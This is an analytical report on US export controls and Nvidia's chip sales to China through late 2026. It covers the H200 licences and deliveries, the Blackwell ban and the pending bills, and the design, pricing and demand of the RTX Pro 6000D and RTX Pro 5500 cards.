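Phillips-Robins therefore argued that the effect of the H200 decision depended on whether Washington licensed a few hundred thousand chips or several million. He noted that officials can specify a quantity in a licence and can revoke it. He also expected delays, because Trump had promised millions of chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, but six months later the Commerce Department had approved only 35,000. Still, he saw little strategic sense in the timing. Trump had won a trade truce in Busan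 without offering any chips, then allowed the H200 six weeks later and apparently got nothing in return. It would also be harder to ask the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China while the United States was selling China chips.

### H200 deliveries

The United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. China then delayed the sales. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August 2026, after Beijing began granting import licences case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The US licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China.

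By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, Reuters reported. Another 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Even if all ten companies had received 10,000, the total would equal about 26,000 B300s by TPP, less than a tenth of what IFP had assumed would be smuggled in 2026. Phillips-Robins had correctly expected a slow start, but Beijing caused more of the delay than he had foreseen.

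Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That figure cannot include all the chips in Hong Kong, because they would then have sold for $4,000 each, less than half the price of an H20. On 17 November Colette Kress, by then the interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping Hopper data-centre chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, attributed "major changes" in its market to "national security dynamics", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

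Kress was standing in for Huang, who had resigned the week before. Huang faced allegations about his private life, including a relationship with a woman suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. He was chief executive again by 3 December, when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee. The woman had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, and senators asked about the relationship and the sales (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China but said the company had complied with export controls. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

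### The Blackwell ban in 2026

Trump met Xi again in Beijing in May 2026, but Washington was still withholding Nvidia's powerful Blackwell chips from China that December. The ban did not stop Nvidia from selling weaker Blackwell cards there, such as the RTX Pro 5500.

Washington also restricted the main legal way around the ban, renting Blackwell chips in other countries. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres anywhere that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This was potentially a larger loss for Chinese companies than the refusal of the B30A, because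 they had been able to rent the full-strength chips.

The ban on Blackwell sales had so far depended on the president, who could have reversed it as he did the H20 ban. The AI Overwatch Act would write it into law. The bill would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to stop licences for other advanced chips. Its sponsor, Republican senator Jim Banks, got it into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July 2026 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Lawmakers also wanted to add the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act. Beijing called the three measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

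The Chip Security Act had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a safeguard on exported chips, and lets it choose among methods such as location checks and periodic audits. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a smuggler could move chips before an audit unless inspectors came at random or on very short notice. This criticism is sound if the department relies on audits alone. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its chips for government audits.

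Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent the three bills needed. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before Huang's hearing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) described this as his first signal of support. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, backed all three bills. At the hearing, Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and now claimed to support it.

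None of the three measures was law by 4 December, though congressional leaders had agreed to include them in the defence bill and expected to publish its text within days. If Congress passes the Overwatch Act in December, the ban will last until at least the middle of 2028. The delay between release and approval for China would then be much longer for Blackwell than for the H200, which Trump approved 21 months after its release.

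## The RTX Pro 6000D and its 2026 successor

While Washington considered the B30A, Nvidia already had a Blackwell card for China that needed no exception. Reuters (2025) reported in May 2025 that the company would launch a cheaper Blackwell chip there. Nvidia began shipping it in September as the RTX Pro 6000D, and the same week China's internet regulator told the country's largest tech companies not to buy it. A year later, some of those companies ordered millions of a similar card at a much higher price.

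### The design

Nvidia published no formal specifications for the 6000D, so most details come from leaks. The card is a cut-down version of the RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card that Nvidia sells in other countries. Wccftech's *NVIDIA RTX 6000D “Blackwell Pro For China” Tested* describes a benchmark listing that showed 19,968 cores instead of 24,064, a lower clock speed, and probably 84 GB of GDDR7 memory instead of 96 GB. The 6000D scored 13% to 22% lower than the full version.

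Wccftech put the RTX Pro 6000D's memory bandwidth at 1,568 gigabytes a second, assuming its memory chips ran as fast as the full card's. A Reuters report published by CP24, *Nvidia’s new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms*, gives 1,398, just below the reported US limit of 1,400. The lower figure is more plausible, since the card would have needed a licence at the higher one. Nvidia could have reached the lower bandwidth by running the same memory about 11% slower.

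The full RTX Pro 6000 has no NVLink, and Nvidia could hardly have added it to the 6000D. The reported combined limit of 1,700 gigabytes a second left about 300 for connections, while even the older NVLink on the H20 uses 900.

Nvidia probably had to slow the card's AI arithmetic as well. It advertises the RTX Pro 6000 at 4,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, but that figure includes sparse calculations, which don't count under the export rules. Without them the speed is 2,000 trillion, for a TPP of 8,000. The 6000D's missing cores and lower clock would reduce this only to about 6,200, but a workstation card must stay below 4,800.

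### What the design cost its users

A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which is too much for one 6000D with its 84 GB of memory. Two cards hold 168 GB, which leaves 28 GB for the text the model is working on.

To generate each token (a fragment of the answer), each card rereads its half of the model, 70 GB, from memory. At 1,398 GB a second this takes 0.05 seconds, so a single user gets at most 20 tokens a second. The model would also need two cards if it ran on H20s, but they could generate up to 57 tokens a second because their memory is nearly three times as fast.

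The two cards must also exchange results over PCIe. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU, which is now banned* compares 64 gigabytes a second for PCIe 4.0 with 900 for Blackwell's NVLink, but the first figure adds both directions and the second counts only one. In one direction, PCIe 4.0 carries about 32 gigabytes a second and PCIe 5.0 about 64. NVLink is therefore 28 times as fast as PCIe 4.0 and 14 times as fast as PCIe 5.0, which the RTX Pro 6000 uses. Nvidia also gives the 14-fold figure. The H20's older NVLink carries 450 gigabytes a second in each direction, 7 times as much as PCIe 5.0.

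The slower connection matters little while the model generates an answer for one user, because the cards exchange only about 2.6 megabytes per fragment. It matters more when the model processes a long prompt. The table estimates the time for a prompt of 10,000 fragments. It uses the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B (80 layers, with two exchanges of 8,192 numbers in each) and assumes a card that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the speed at which its TPP would reach 4,800.

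| | Two cards | Eight cards |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2.3 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Exchange over PCIe 5.0 | 0.4 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Exchange over Blackwell's NVLink | 0.03 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

With two cards, PCIe adds less than a fifth to the time. With eight, exchanging data between them takes longer than the arithmetic, so adding cards helps little. Training a large model takes far more cards, so the slow connection would hold it back even more.

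### Reception in September 2025

The 6000D cost about 50,000 yuan, or $7,000. Two people who knew of procurement discussions told Reuters that some large companies had decided not to order it because it was expensive for what it did. In tests of samples, it was slower than the RTX 5090, Nvidia's best gaming card. The United States bans the 5090 from China, but grey-market sellers there offered it for less than half the price of a 6000D. Tom's Hardware reported that some sellers had modified 5090s to hold 80 GB or 128 GB of memory.

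| | RTX Pro 6000D | RTX 5090 (unmodified) | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | about $7,000 | about $3,500 | $10,000–12,000 |
| Memory | 84 GB | 32 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.4 TB per second | 1.8 TB per second | 4.0 TB per second |
| Price per GB of memory | $83 | $109 | $104–125 |
| Bandwidth per $1,000 | 200 GB per second | 510 GB per second | 330–400 GB per second |

The 6000D offered the least speed per dollar of the three but had the cheapest memory. Holding the 70-billion-parameter model would take five unmodified 5090s, which cost $17,500, or two 6000Ds, which cost $14,000. The 5090 was therefore the better buy mainly for models that fit into 32 GB, or for buyers willing to use modified cards.

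Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also had reasons to wait. They wanted to know whether Nvidia would fill their H20 orders, and they hoped Washington would approve the B30A. The B30A was to cost about three times as much as a 6000D, but it had NVLink and nearly three times the memory bandwidth.

Banks had expected far more interest. JPMorgan forecast in August that Nvidia would produce about 1.5 million 6000Ds in the second half of 2025, and Morgan Stanley had said in July that 2 million were in the pipeline. At $7,000 each, those volumes would have brought in $10.5 billion to $14 billion.

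### The order from China's internet regulator

The Cyberspace Administration of China told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance in mid-September to stop testing the 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The Financial Times also reported the order, and at first wrote that it covered "all" of Nvidia's AI chips. It later removed the word "all", according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). The regulator did not publish the order, so its reasons can only be inferred.

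Tom's Hardware suggested that the regulator's order might be the real reason for the weak demand. The order may have contributed, since both reports came out in the same week, but buyers' complaints about price and test results concerned the card itself. The card's weaknesses can't explain the order either, because a regulator would not need to forbid purchases if nobody wanted the card. Several companies had indicated that they would buy tens of thousands of cards and had begun testing them with Nvidia's server suppliers.

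A better explanation is that China wanted to protect its chipmakers. Officials had already summoned Tencent and ByteDance to explain why they were buying H20s, and Tom's Hardware reports that China required state-backed cloud companies to buy at least half of their AI chips from domestic suppliers. An inference card also competed more directly with Huawei's chips than a training chip would have. The officials had also raised security concerns about the H20, but Nvidia denied that its products had backdoors.

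The order may also have been a bargaining move. Days earlier, Beijing had found that Nvidia had violated Chinese antitrust law (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges as Beijing tries to push homegrown*), and Chinese and American officials were holding trade talks in Madrid that week. By rejecting a weak card, Beijing could signal that it wanted a stronger one, such as the B30A. However, Beijing later held up imports of the much stronger H200 too, which fits protectionism better than bargaining. It may still have had both aims in September.

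### Later purchases and Nvidia's other China chip

Chinese companies later bought the 6000D. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards to make up for a shortage of AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026), which appears to draw on the same report, names the 6000D and the RTX Pro 5000 among the cards that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had been buying.

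The million therefore very probably includes 6000Ds, but neither account gives a number. The RTX Pro 5000 may make up much of the total. By Wccftech's figures, the version sold worldwide has a memory bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes a second and a TPP of about 4,100, so it is already within the US limits.

Prices also show that demand for the 6000D recovered. Nvidia has stopped making the card, and its price in China has since doubled, according to *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026), a South Korean summary of Reuters' reporting. The early verdict that the card was a failure was right about September 2025 but not about the following year. Even so, sales probably fell well short of the banks' forecasts. The banks forecast more 6000Ds for half a year than the number of all such cards reported for a full year.

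Grey-market trade in stronger chips continued alongside these legal purchases. According to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and company disclosures and found projects worth over $3.2 billion tied to restricted Nvidia chips, many of them H100s and H200s. The total includes planned as well as finished projects, so it does not measure deliveries.

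In August 2026 The Information reported that Nvidia would ship small batches of another chip, a language processing unit (LPU), to Chinese customers by the end of the year. Liu cited two employees in *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* and wrote that several customers had already placed orders. An LPU works alongside GPUs to speed up a chatbot's answers, as 황 (2026) explains in *엔비디아, 中 전용 LPU 출시설 부인⋯"로드맵에 없다*. The chip uses technology that Nvidia licensed from the startup Groq, and Nvidia had reportedly adapted it and its software to US export rules.

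Nvidia called the report incorrect. A spokesperson said the company had no LPU sales in China and "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Denies Report it is Rolling Out China AI Chip By Year-End* (2026). That rules out a special version for China, but not later sales of a standard LPU there.

### The RTX Pro 5500

Nvidia launched the RTX Pro 5500, a Blackwell workstation card, in September 2026. *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026), on the Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu, lists it with 84 GB of GDDR7 memory, like the 6000D, and as many cores as the RTX 5090. That is 21,760 cores, 9% more than the 6000D, but 권 describes the two cards' performance as similar.

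Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* calls the card fully compliant with US restrictions. The card presumably falls under the exemption for chips that are not data-centre products. The exemption depends on how Nvidia designs and markets the card rather than on how the buyer uses it, so Chinese companies can apparently run large-scale AI services on the cards without changing the cards' legal status. If BIS classified the 5500 as a data-centre product, the lower limit of 2,400 would apply.

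In October, Chinese regulators were still examining whether companies really needed the cards, China Money Network reports, but this did not deter buyers. Reuters found that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million at about $11,400 each, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. Two weeks later, Bloomberg put all Chinese orders at $70 billion, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. The latest figures are from The Information, cited by 정 (2026) in *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*.

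| Date of report (2026) | Chinese orders | Expected supply |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October | more than 2 million | deliveries after 2026 |
| 20 October | more than 6 million | 5% to 10% of orders; at most 3 million made worldwide in 2027 |
| 4 November | about 6 million ($70 billion) | tens of thousands, or about 1%, within a few months |
| 2 December | more than 10 million | 6 million made over one to two years |

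The supply figures are compatible because they cover different periods. Nvidia planned to send samples in December and begin commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027, so 1% is an estimate for the first few months. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) puts the period at four months. Reuters' sources expected Nvidia to reserve much of its manufacturing capacity at TSMC for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

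The orders probably overstate what Chinese companies will buy. A company that expects to receive a tenth of its order has good reason to ask for ten times as many cards as it needs. Almost all the figures also come from anonymous sources. One exception comes from Tansun Technology, a Shenzhen-listed company, which disclosed on 13 October that it would buy 20,000 cards and warned that shortages or foreign restrictions could delay or reduce the delivery.

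Even so, the card could add a good deal of computing power. With a TPP just under 4,800 per card, at least 12.5 cards would be needed to match the arithmetic of one B300, so 3 million would equal at most 240,000 B300s. That is close to Huawei's entire 2026 output, estimated at 232,000 B300 equivalents. The first 1% of deliveries, about 60,000 cards, would equal fewer than 5,000 B300s.

### Why demand changed

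The 5500 costs about 63% more than the 6000D did at launch and performs similarly, so demand must have changed mainly because Chinese companies' other options did. In 2025 they hoped Washington would allow stronger chips. Two of Reuters' sources said this hope had faded as the restrictions stayed in place and computing power remained scarce. China Money Network puts the domestic supply of AI chips in 2026 at 3.5 million and demand at more than 5 million.

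Buyers want the 5500 mainly for inference, where its design is less of a handicap. They would need at least $142,000 worth of the cards to match the computing speed of one $53,000 B300. But if the 5500's memory bandwidth is close to the limit of 1.4 terabytes per second, they would need only about $65,000 worth to match the B300's bandwidth, which matters more for inference. These sums leave out servers, networking and electricity, which all cost more when there are more cards.

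The cards may also be of some use for training. ByteDance and other companies found in early tests that they could connect large numbers of 5500s to do pretraining, the first and most demanding stage of training, on small models. This would use more electricity and cost more to run than pretraining on data-centre chips.

Orders then grew as it became harder to rent chips abroad. In early November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia had set its cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a B300 rack had risen to $2.8 million. Chinese companies were rushing to secure capacity before Washington acted, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity as spy scandal* (The Business Times, 2026). The US rule on overseas data centres followed that month. *Jensen Huang is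 back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) says that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. Companies had placed the first 6 million orders by October, so the new rule cannot explain those, but it may account for part of the later rise to 10 million.

The shortage also helps Chinese chipmakers. Reuters reported on 2 December that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance would shift part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and rented computing to domestic chips. But Chinese manufacturers have too little capacity to replace Nvidia, and Huawei was already limiting its sales abroad in September to serve customers at home, according to its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun.
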